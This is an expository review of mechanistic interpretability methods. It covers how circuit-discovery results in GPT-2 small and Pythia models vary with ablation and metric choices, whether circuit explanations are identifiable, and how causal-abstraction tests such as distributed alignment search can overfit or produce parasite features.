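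The way researchers average a circuit's scores can change the result even when the runs are identical. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit scores 98 per cent if its average is divided by the model's, but 538 per cent if the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 1,000, are averaged. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that is faithful on average may therefore be a poor account of many individual runs.

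Some of these differences reflect different questions rather than errors. Overwriting an activation with zero removes everything it carried, including the information that the next word should be a name, while overwriting it with an average over similar prompts removes only what differs between those prompts. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and averages for finding only how the model chooses between names. They tested this idea on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuits, but all three recovered them perfectly when the researchers defined the true circuits with the same kind of ablation as the search.

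That helps only if researchers report which question they asked, and there is no simple way to correct for differences between settings. Miller and colleagues got higher scores by overwriting edges than by overwriting whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite when they used ACDC to find circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of each of its components than when they kept only the edges ACDC had selected.

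Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once on the indirect-object task, using Miller and colleagues' software. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges. This is partly because the circuits differed in size, since a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 1,000-edge circuit shares only 1 per cent of the combined edges. But even among pairs of equal size, 27 per cent differed in whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of equal size. The paper is a single-author preprint about one small model, and it leaves open whether choosing the settings more carefully would single out one circuit. Other experiments have addressed that question directly.

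### The circuit for a task and the circuit for a run

Wang and colleagues' circuit describes GPT-2 small's average behaviour over many prompts. To explain why the model answered "Mary" on one occasion, we need to know what happened in that run, and an average can hide this. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference in half the runs and nothing in the rest, while another head adds 2 only in the other half. Each has an average effect of 1. If we kept only heads with an average effect above 1.5, the circuit would include neither, although every run depended on one of them.

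In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass. When a head attends to a token, their method looks for the signals from earlier components that caused it to. Each signal is the part of one component's output that lies along one direction. The method removes signals, strongest first, until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. Researchers don't need to choose a corrupted prompt, but they still need to choose a threshold. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

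In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the indirect-object task fell into two clear clusters, depending on whether the prompt named the right person first or second. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had earlier reported subtle differences between these prompts. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the sentence instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such clusters prompt families.

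The families in GPT-2 small share many heads. One name mover, for example, works in both families but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, the signal seems to mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model produced these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. If the descriptions are right, a list of heads would be too coarse to distinguish the two ways of finding the name.

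These families are natural candidates for the process types needed to judge reliability, because they group runs by what happened inside the model. But the number of families depends on how similar two circuits have to be to count as one type. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits divided first by the order of the names and then by language within each order, so a run on a French prompt belongs to both a broad family and a narrower one. Franco and colleagues traced only runs in which the model chose the right name. To calculate either family's success rate, someone would have to trace the failures too and assign each one to a family.

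## Is there only one circuit behind a behaviour?

Two researchers who study the same behaviour with different settings can find circuits that share few edges. One researcher may have made a mistake or used too few prompts. But both circuits might also pass every test either researcher would think to run, in which case working more carefully won't show which is right.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Suppose we know that $y = abx$ and want to find $a$ and $b$ by measuring $x$ and $y$. With enough measurements we can determine the product $ab$, but $a$ and $b$ themselves are not identifiable. If the product is 6, for example, we can't tell whether $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3 or the other way round, however many measurements we take.

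Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call explanations of a behaviour identifiable if only one explanation can meet a fixed set of standards. They count two explanations as incompatible if both concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. So having both a coarse and a fine description of one process doesn't count against identifiability.

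### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit, which nobody can do in GPT-2 small. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They searched it in two ways. In the first, they listed every possible circuit and checked whether each one still computed XOR with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five did so without error. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

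In the second search, they began with an algorithm that builds XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could act as each gate. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a run on a different input, made the matching change in the algorithm, and compared the two outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

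Counting these explanations separately overstates how much some of them differ. In a second XOR network from the paper, one neuron's activation is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one input is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. If a researcher treats everything above −0.003 as "on", the neuron computes NAND, which is on unless both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it computes NOR, which is on only when both inputs are 0. Both labels are accurate, but each merges two of the three cases the neuron distinguishes.

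Two of the algorithms that fit this second network are even more alike. One combines OR with NAND and the other combines NOR with AND, but they use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as "on". However, either of two neurons in the network can serve as the OR gate, so explanations can also differ in where the computation happens. The 85 working circuits are also hard to dismiss, although some may be others with a few idle edges added. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

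The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first count is an underestimate because they skipped circuits that kept more than 70 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

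Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The average number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then changed little. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has fewer neurons to spare for each.

A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also has vastly more to do, so we can't extrapolate from them in either direction. XOR is also an unusually weak test because, apart from some added noise, it has only four possible inputs. Two explanations therefore have very few chances to make different predictions. With a language model, researchers can always test the explanations on another prompt.

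Méloux and colleagues also trained and checked one larger network, which tells handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output, and any circuit for the earlier layers could continue into any of these. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. That seems fair, but we can't infer from their counts how many good explanations a language model's behaviour has.

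### How much of the variation is noise?

The circuits researchers find in a real language model can also vary because they used a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish this instability, which more data could in principle remove, from non-identifiability, which more data could not remove.

They first measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. Researchers average over many prompts to reduce this noise, but they then apply a cut-off, so a small error in the average can decide whether an edge is included. Suppose the cut-off is an average effect of 1, and an edge has a true average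 of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 1.2 between prompts. In a sample of 100 prompts, the estimated average will typically be off by 0.12, so the edge will be left out about a third of the time.

To test how this affects whole circuits, the researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and ran the search again on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits shared 56 per cent of their combined edges. The overlap was 79 per cent for newly generated datasets and 80 per cent for reworded prompts. It may have been lower for the redrawn datasets because each one leaves out, on average, more than a third of the original prompts and repeats others. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under this kind of redrawing is above 80 per cent.

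Researchers also changed the settings while keeping the data fixed. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit for the indirect-object task shared only 7 per cent of its edges with the most typical circuit. But the circuits compared had only 3 to 12 edges, and they gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. Circuits this inaccurate can differ for many reasons, so finding out whether a behaviour has several explanations requires comparing circuits that usually give the same answer as the full model.

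### Circuits that differ but do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy a sequence. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran the ACDC search on three fresh datasets for each condition in five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

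The models initially seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words, because two circuits for the same frequency band shared more edges than two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5 per cent within a band and 36.6 per cent between bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, ranging from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points across the five models.

If the extra edges for rare words specifically handle rare words, they should help less with common ones. The researchers tested this by starting with the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then adding the edges found in only one condition's circuit. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition they came from and only slightly less, 73.3 points, on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The gains in the smallest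 model followed a similar pattern but were smaller, at 12.2 points on the condition the edges came from and 9.9 on the others.

The condition-specific edges weren't essential either. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy on their own. Adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that the circuits look different but implement the same computation, a mismatch they call phantom specialisation.

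They support this with an experiment on the full models. They took the whole vector at the last position from a run on one band and put it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. The vector may already contain the answer by then, so the result is stronger evidence that the model stores its answers in a common format than that it computes them in the same way.

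Finding no difference is informative only if the test would have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two known methods. One opening symbol meant that the network should copy an answer from the prompt, as in the main task, and another meant that it should ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both methods. In six of these, switching off the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, while switching off the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged recall but not copying.

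In these six networks, the same procedure found circuits that shared 79 per cent of their edges when they were for the same method and 21 per cent when they were for different methods. Edges found only for one method did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect two separate mechanisms when training has kept them well apart. It might still miss a subtler difference in a language model, particularly because ACDC kept or removed each edge for all positions in the prompt at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the transfer test showing it.

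The researchers tried a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Edges again transferred well between bands, and those found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. On this task, however, circuits for different bands differed about as much as repeated circuits for the same band, so there was little apparent specialisation.

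Whether the copying circuits seem unique depends on whether the evaluation is edge-level or source-level. Suppose the search keeps the edge from head A to head B but drops the one from A to head C. An edge-level evaluation lets A's clean output reach only B, while a source-level evaluation also lets it reach C because A belongs to the circuit. Source-level evaluation makes circuits look much more accurate. It also makes them look more alike, because two circuits with the same heads but different edges between them count as the same circuit. Researchers who list only components could therefore agree on the list but disagree about how the components are connected.

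### One task and thousands of analyses

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the method mostly the same. Mahale did the reverse, crossing seven analytic choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Of the 18,480 planned analyses, 15,840 remained after one of the software's search options failed to run. No circuit met the required score in 8,279 of these, so the results come from the other 7,561.

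Mahale wanted to know what would happen if a company used a circuit as evidence in a regulatory filing. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including an account of their general logic. Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns any circuit into one of nine short standard statements about which layers matter most (early, middle or late) and how spread out the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

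The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random yield different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses yield statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For these circuits it was 73.2 per cent. The most common result, found in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, found in 28.5 per cent, was a sparse circuit in late layers.

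Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, because the software produced circuits with anywhere from 10 to 10,000 edges. Circuits of equal size still differed in their layers 27 per cent of the time, which is harder to dismiss. Holding the metric constant reduced the original disagreement rate to 59.4 per cent, and holding any of the other six choices constant changed it by no more than about 3 points.

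Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is fit to file. The company first lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs the analyses and finds the share $\pi^*$ that yield the most common statement. The statement is "filable" at a tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

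With a tolerance of 20 per cent, four in five analyses would have to agree. The indirect-object circuits reached 41.1 per cent, so they fail. They also fail with every coarser or finer version of the statement that Mahale tried.

The rule spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But a company could pass it by listing fewer choices or making its statement vaguer, and a program with only one possible statement would always pass. Mahale found that random circuits with at least 1,000 edges all yielded the same statement, because they touch every component in the network. These circuits would pass the rule without explaining anything. The rule could catch a statement that depends on one analyst's settings, but a regulator would also need evidence that the circuits work and that random circuits of the same size don't yield the same statement.

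### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Mahale argues that a high flip rate matters because the circuits in the grid don't succeed on the same prompts, so analysts aren't merely choosing between circuits that do the same thing. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time, for example, will agree on about 90 per cent of prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

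This appears to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, but the two studies compared different things:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices of method, including the sample of prompts |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80 per cent of the full model's, except in the smallest model | From 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for the largest |
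| Test of interchangeability | Whether edges found for one condition help with the others | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |

The studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Mahale's random seed controlled which prompts went into the sample, and fixing it lowered the flip rate only from 73.2 to 73.1 per cent. This fits the finding that fresh samples give circuits that work equally well. As for changes in method, Miller and colleagues had already argued that overwriting activations with zeros tests something different from overwriting them with averages, so two circuits found in these ways needn't conflict. The success of the Pythia circuits also depended on the type of ablation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated them by overwriting activations with zeros, accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to nothing.

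The quality of the circuits matters at least as much. About a third of Mahale's analyses chose a circuit with only 10 edges. The smallest circuits were right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two names. They were kept largely because of one metric, comprehensiveness. Only 13 of the 3,960 analyses that used it were discarded. Comprehensiveness usually measures how much performance the model loses without the circuit, and removing a few edges can hurt performance even if those edges can't do the task alone. Of the analyses that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone, 78 per cent were discarded.

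A circuit that can't do the task may include some parts that matter, but it doesn't fully explain how the model does the task. Many of Mahale's circuits are therefore failed explanations rather than competing ones. Larger circuits were more accurate, and at 5,000 edges or more they all yielded the same statement. Random circuits of that size do too, so this agreement isn't evidence that the analysts had found the same mechanism.

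Leaving out the poor circuits doesn't completely remove the conflict, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those at which circuits were right 95 per cent of the time. But Bayat Makou and colleagues may have found much the same thing. In their four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88 to 96 per cent across these models, so they would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement figures therefore don't show that these circuits fail on the same prompts either.

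The most likely reconciliation is that accurate circuits from one method are interchangeable on average but not on individual prompts. They could still describe the same algorithm. When the full model is right and a circuit is wrong, the circuit is probably missing something the model uses, and two circuits may be missing different things. The choice of circuit might not matter for estimating how often the model succeeds at a task, but it could matter a good deal for explaining a particular answer, because one circuit may produce that answer while the other doesn't. A proper test would take only the accurate circuits from a grid like Mahale's, exclude those too large to be informative, and check whether edges found with one method improve the circuits found with another. Mahale has planned a smaller version of the grid for Pythia-160m.

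### What repeated searches can recover

Researchers may be able to accept unstable circuits if the important parts are stable. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted every edge equally in their variance analysis, which could hide a stable core surrounded by edges that appear in only some of the circuits.

In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges turned up in all three searches on the same band. Among edges found for every condition, 57 to 82 per cent did, depending on the model, compared with about 1 per cent of edges found for a single condition. The edges found for every condition also make sense as an explanation, because they connect most of the heads that attend to the previous word and the induction heads that use this information to copy what came next. Earlier research had already identified this as the standard copying mechanism.

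Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend searching at least three times and keeping the edges that most searches find. For models with a billion or more parameters, they recommend at least five searches. Combining searches raised accuracy by about 5 points in their experiments, but it takes a lot of computing time. Finding the 75 circuits took roughly 736 hours on graphics processors.

A vote like this can reduce noise, but it can't establish that a circuit is unique. Suppose either of two edges is enough to pass a name through the model. A search that always tests the left edge first will remove it, because the right edge still works, and then keep the right edge. Every repetition will give the same circuit, although one with the left edge instead would work just as well.

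A majority vote across circuits can also discard something the behaviour depends on. If three edges are interchangeable and each search keeps one at random, each edge will appear in about a third of the circuits, so the vote will remove all three. Something similar may explain why the edges common to all five conditions did so badly on their own in the largest Pythia model, even though those found in most conditions did well.

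Voting across methods would be even harder, because the circuits in Mahale's grid usually had few edges in common. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a search could instead return a probability distribution over circuits. Unlike a single circuit, a distribution could show researchers which edges nearly always appear and which tend to replace each other.

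## How is a claim about the network's algorithm tested?

Even if repeated searches settled which heads and MLP blocks a network uses to add three numbers, researchers could still disagree about what those parts compute. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, as in $(a+b)+c$, or start with the last two, as in $a+(b+c)$. Researchers can't tell which from the network's answers alone, because both algorithms always give the same total.

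The two algorithms differ in their intermediate steps. The first has the variable $S = a+b$, and the second has $T = b+c$. If a researcher changes the intermediate value during a run, the two algorithms predict different totals.

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run. Let the base input be 2+3+4 and the source input 7+1+3. In the first algorithm, S is 5 for the base and 8 for the source. Replacing 5 with 8 and finishing the sum gives 8+4 = 12. In the second algorithm, T changes from 7 to 4, which gives 2+4 = 6.

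The researcher then does the same to the network. She runs it on the source input, copies the activation she thinks stands for S into the run on the base input, and lets that run finish. An output of 12 supports the first algorithm, while 6 suggests she has found T instead. If the output is still 9, the copied activation made no difference. If it is 11, the source's total, she has probably copied the whole answer.

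In ordinary activation patching, a researcher measures how much the output changes. Here the algorithm also has to predict what it changes to. The share of predictions that come true is the interchange intervention accuracy. Here are invented results for four pairs of inputs:

| Base | Source | S from the source | c from the base | Predicted total | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+3+4 | 7+1+3 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
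| 5+1+6 | 2+2+9 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1+1+7 | 4+5+2 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 8+3+2 | 1+4+6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

The network matches three of the four predictions, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. In the last row, it gave the ordinary total for the base input. The choice of pairs also matters. If the source for 2+3+4 had been 1+4+9, S would have been 5 in both runs, and the network could have passed by giving its usual answer, 9.

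### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction is the general relation that these experiments test for. Beckers and Halpern defined it in 2019 for causal models of any kind, and Geiger and colleagues later applied it to neural networks. It needs two translations. The first, $\tau$, turns a state of the network, meaning all its activations in a run, into a state of the algorithm. The second, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ in the set under study,

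$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then apply it to the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state, which mathematicians call commuting. In the example, we follow the left-hand route by copying an activation into the run on 2+3+4, which should produce a state that translates as "S is 8 and the total is 12". We follow the right-hand route by setting S to 8 in the algorithm, which also gives 12.

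Some descriptions meet this condition too easily to be interesting. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that even a table of a network's inputs and outputs counts as a causal abstraction of it, one with only two variables. A claim about the algorithm is worth testing because it also describes variables between the input and the output. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement between the proposed algorithm and the network doesn't show where in the network each variable is. Researchers also need an alignment, which assigns each variable a separate group of activations and leaves the rest unused.

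### Searching for a variable

Early tests looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. But a network can easily spread a variable over neurons that also carry something else. Suppose one neuron's activation is $S+2c$ and another's is $2S-c$. Neither neuron holds $S$ alone, but the first plus twice the second is $5S$, and twice the first minus the second is $5c$.

For the base input 2+3+4, the two activations are 13 and 6. For the source input 7+1+3, they are 14 and 13. Copying only the first neuron's activation from source to base gives 14 and 6, which corresponds to S = 5.2 and c = 4.4, so it changes both variables but sets neither correctly. To change S to 8 and leave c at 4, the researcher has to set the neurons to 16 and 12. She can do this by converting the activations to new coordinates, one for S and one for c, replacing the S coordinate with its value from the source input,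 and converting back.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such coordinates automatically. Geiger and colleagues introduced it, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. The researcher first picks a layer and decides how many coordinates S may take up. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate mixes many neurons. For each pair of inputs, it makes the swap

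$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation and $\phi$ is the alignment map, here a rotation. The network finishes the run from $h'$, and DAS compares its output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights never change. After many thousands of pairs, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that DAS hasn't used.

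DAS evaluates only the final output, so any swap that makes the network answer 12 counts as a success, regardless of how S's coordinates map to the number 8.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then for any network that does a task and any algorithm for that task, some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

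| Assumption | How plausible is it? |
|---|---|
| We could list all the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | True of text and of digital images |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Practically certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding, but not guaranteed for every network |
| At every layer, each possible output follows from some activation | May fail in theory for language models, but seems to hold in practice |
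| The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | Likely when the network is large and the algorithm is simple |
| The network does the task correctly | True of most networks that people want to explain |

The earlier three-number sum shows why the theorem holds. Every input gives a different activation, so the activation for 7+1+3 contains enough information to recover all three numbers. A flexible enough map can turn this activation into coordinates that each encode the whole input as a single number. Every coordinate then determines S, not just the one assigned to it.

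The swap puts the code for 7+1+3 in S's place and leaves the code for 2+3+4 everywhere else. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can turn it back into any activation that isn't already assigned to another code, including one that makes the rest of the network answer 12. By assumption, at least one activation leads to 12, and very small changes to it don't change the answer, so infinitely many activations lead to 12. There are more of them than there are mixtures, so each mixture can have its own activation and the map stays reversible.

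The same method works for $a+(b+c)$. The coordinate now stands for T, and the map turns the mixture into an activation that makes the network answer 6. In both cases, the map contains the arithmetic that the researcher meant to find in the network. Philosophers have made similar arguments about whether every physical system runs every program. Méloux and colleagues had already found several algorithms that fit one small network, but they didn't suggest that every algorithm would fit.

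The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting because it relies on knowing exactly what the network does with every possible activation.

### Maps for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether they can be found in practice. In one task, the network receives four short lists of numbers. The right answer is "true" if the first two lists match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. One obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The networks had three layers of 16 neurons and did the task almost perfectly.

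Where the network seemed to keep the results of its two checks depended on the kind of alignment map used. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, but with non-linear maps it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Non-linear maps even scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

A different algorithm, which stores the whole first list and does all the comparing later, scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists for it too. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99 per cent on those examples, but with the full training set of 1.28 million, the score never rose above 55 per cent, even on the training examples. The researchers concluded that their maps were probably too small to hold anything as complicated as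 the map in the proof.

They also tested language models on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the prompt names the person giving something away first or second. They used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to all four models before the models had been trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map scored close to 100 per cent from the start, so anyone judging by that score alone would have credited the model with an algorithm for a task it couldn't yet do.

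Researchers can respond by allowing only linear maps, but they may then miss variables that the network does represent. Suppose a network represents S and c by a point on a plane, with S as the point's distance from the centre and c as its angle. Changing S alone means moving the point straight towards or away from the centre. No single linear map turns this into swapping one coordinate for every point, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network doesn't compute S. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some real networks do encode information non-linearly, including recurrent networks that store sequences. They use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between missing such variables and finding variables everywhere.

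### Restricting the maps

One possible solution is to use maps with the right amount of flexibility. Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps on networks they had trained to use a particular algorithm, so the correct answer was known. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is equivalent to "q and (p or r)", where p, q and r each say whether two lists match. An algorithm based on the first formula computes "p and q" and "q and r" as intermediate steps, while one based on the second computes "q" and "p or r".

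Researchers built one algorithm into the second layer of one network and a rival algorithm into the same layer of another. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored about 100 per cent at that layer in each network. The other algorithm scored about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100 per cent in both networks.

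So linear maps can tell rival algorithms apart. But the training had given each variable its own neurons, which made the variables easy for a linear map to find, so the experiment doesn't show how well linear maps would work on a network that learned its algorithm through ordinary training. The wrong algorithm can also score 75 per cent, so a score well above chance isn't enough to show that a network uses the proposed algorithm.

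Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of showing what information the activations contain. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, such as reporting a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, but say the debate was never resolved. In their own experiments, the linear map's score rose during training at about the same time as the language model's ability to do the task. They took this as a reason to favour linear maps but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned some of the task.

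Another way to restrict the test is to try the map on unfamiliar inputs. The language-model results above came from new sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent, and the linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the map for the random network had memorised something about particular names, while the map for the trained network had captured something more general. The result covers only one model and one task, but the check takes little effort and is worth running whenever the map is flexible.

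The same experiments suggest using random networks as a baseline. If a map scores 100 per cent on a network with random weights, the same score on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. It is much stronger evidence if the map scores only 50 per cent on the random network. This baseline measures how much of the score the map can produce by itself, but not whether the trained network normally uses the activations the map found.

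### Success through an unused pathway

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. It requires two directions in the activations. Activations differ between inputs along the first direction, but this has no effect on the output. They hardly differ along the second, although a change there would affect the output. An intervention along a line between the two can use the difference in the first direction to activate the second. The output then changes as predicted, even though neither direction produces this behavior in an ordinary run.

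Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction which later layers ignore isn't necessarily a mistake. A variable that the model uses may lie partly along such a direction, so an intervention that moves the variable will also move along that direction. They also argued that the supposed illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. Geiger, who had helped develop DAS, co-authored both papers.

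Makelov and colleagues' examples relied on directions that are inactive in normal use, so it was unclear how much the problem mattered in practice. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which both directions can be active and can represent quite different things. It begins with a thought experiment about a model that correctly continues "The man next to the counter" with "is". In a version with invented numbers, one direction controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and +1 giving "are". An added neuron, connected to nothing, has an activation of −2 for a man and +2 for a woman.

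A sentence about a man then has the activations (−2, −1), and a sentence about a woman has (2, −1). The model continues both with "is". If the alignment map uses the diagonal along which both numbers rise together, the woman's activation is ahead of the man's by (2, 2) along that diagonal. Swapping the diagonal coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's changes (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". By this test, the model's choice between singular and plural verbs depends on the subject's gender, which it plainly doesn't.

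Millière and Buckner describe interventionism, a theory of causation that helps to locate the error. On this theory, one thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays the same. The gender neuron fails this condition because changing it alone has no effect. The diagonal meets the condition because moving along the diagonal also changes the activation that controls the verb. So the intervention did affect the output, and the error is to conclude that gender normally affects the verb in this way.

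Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create such a parasite feature if the model has one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that controls the output, even an unrelated one, and if the groups are tight enough compared with the gap between them. The proof relies partly on stretching the difference between the groups until it is big enough to change the output, so forbidding maps to stretch anything might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) already limits stretching by the linear maps it uses to compare networks. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result, under stricter assumptions, for rotations, which don't stretch anything.

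The hypothesis that a model carries a 1 when it adds is much more plausible than the hypothesis that gender controls the verb, and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes the carry as a possible variable. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. If it uses a carry, copying "no carry" from 18+11 into the run on 27+64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotating the activations did not produce this change reliably. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tried a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and applies a further linear map to two of the new coordinates, and it worked well, particularly in layer 20.

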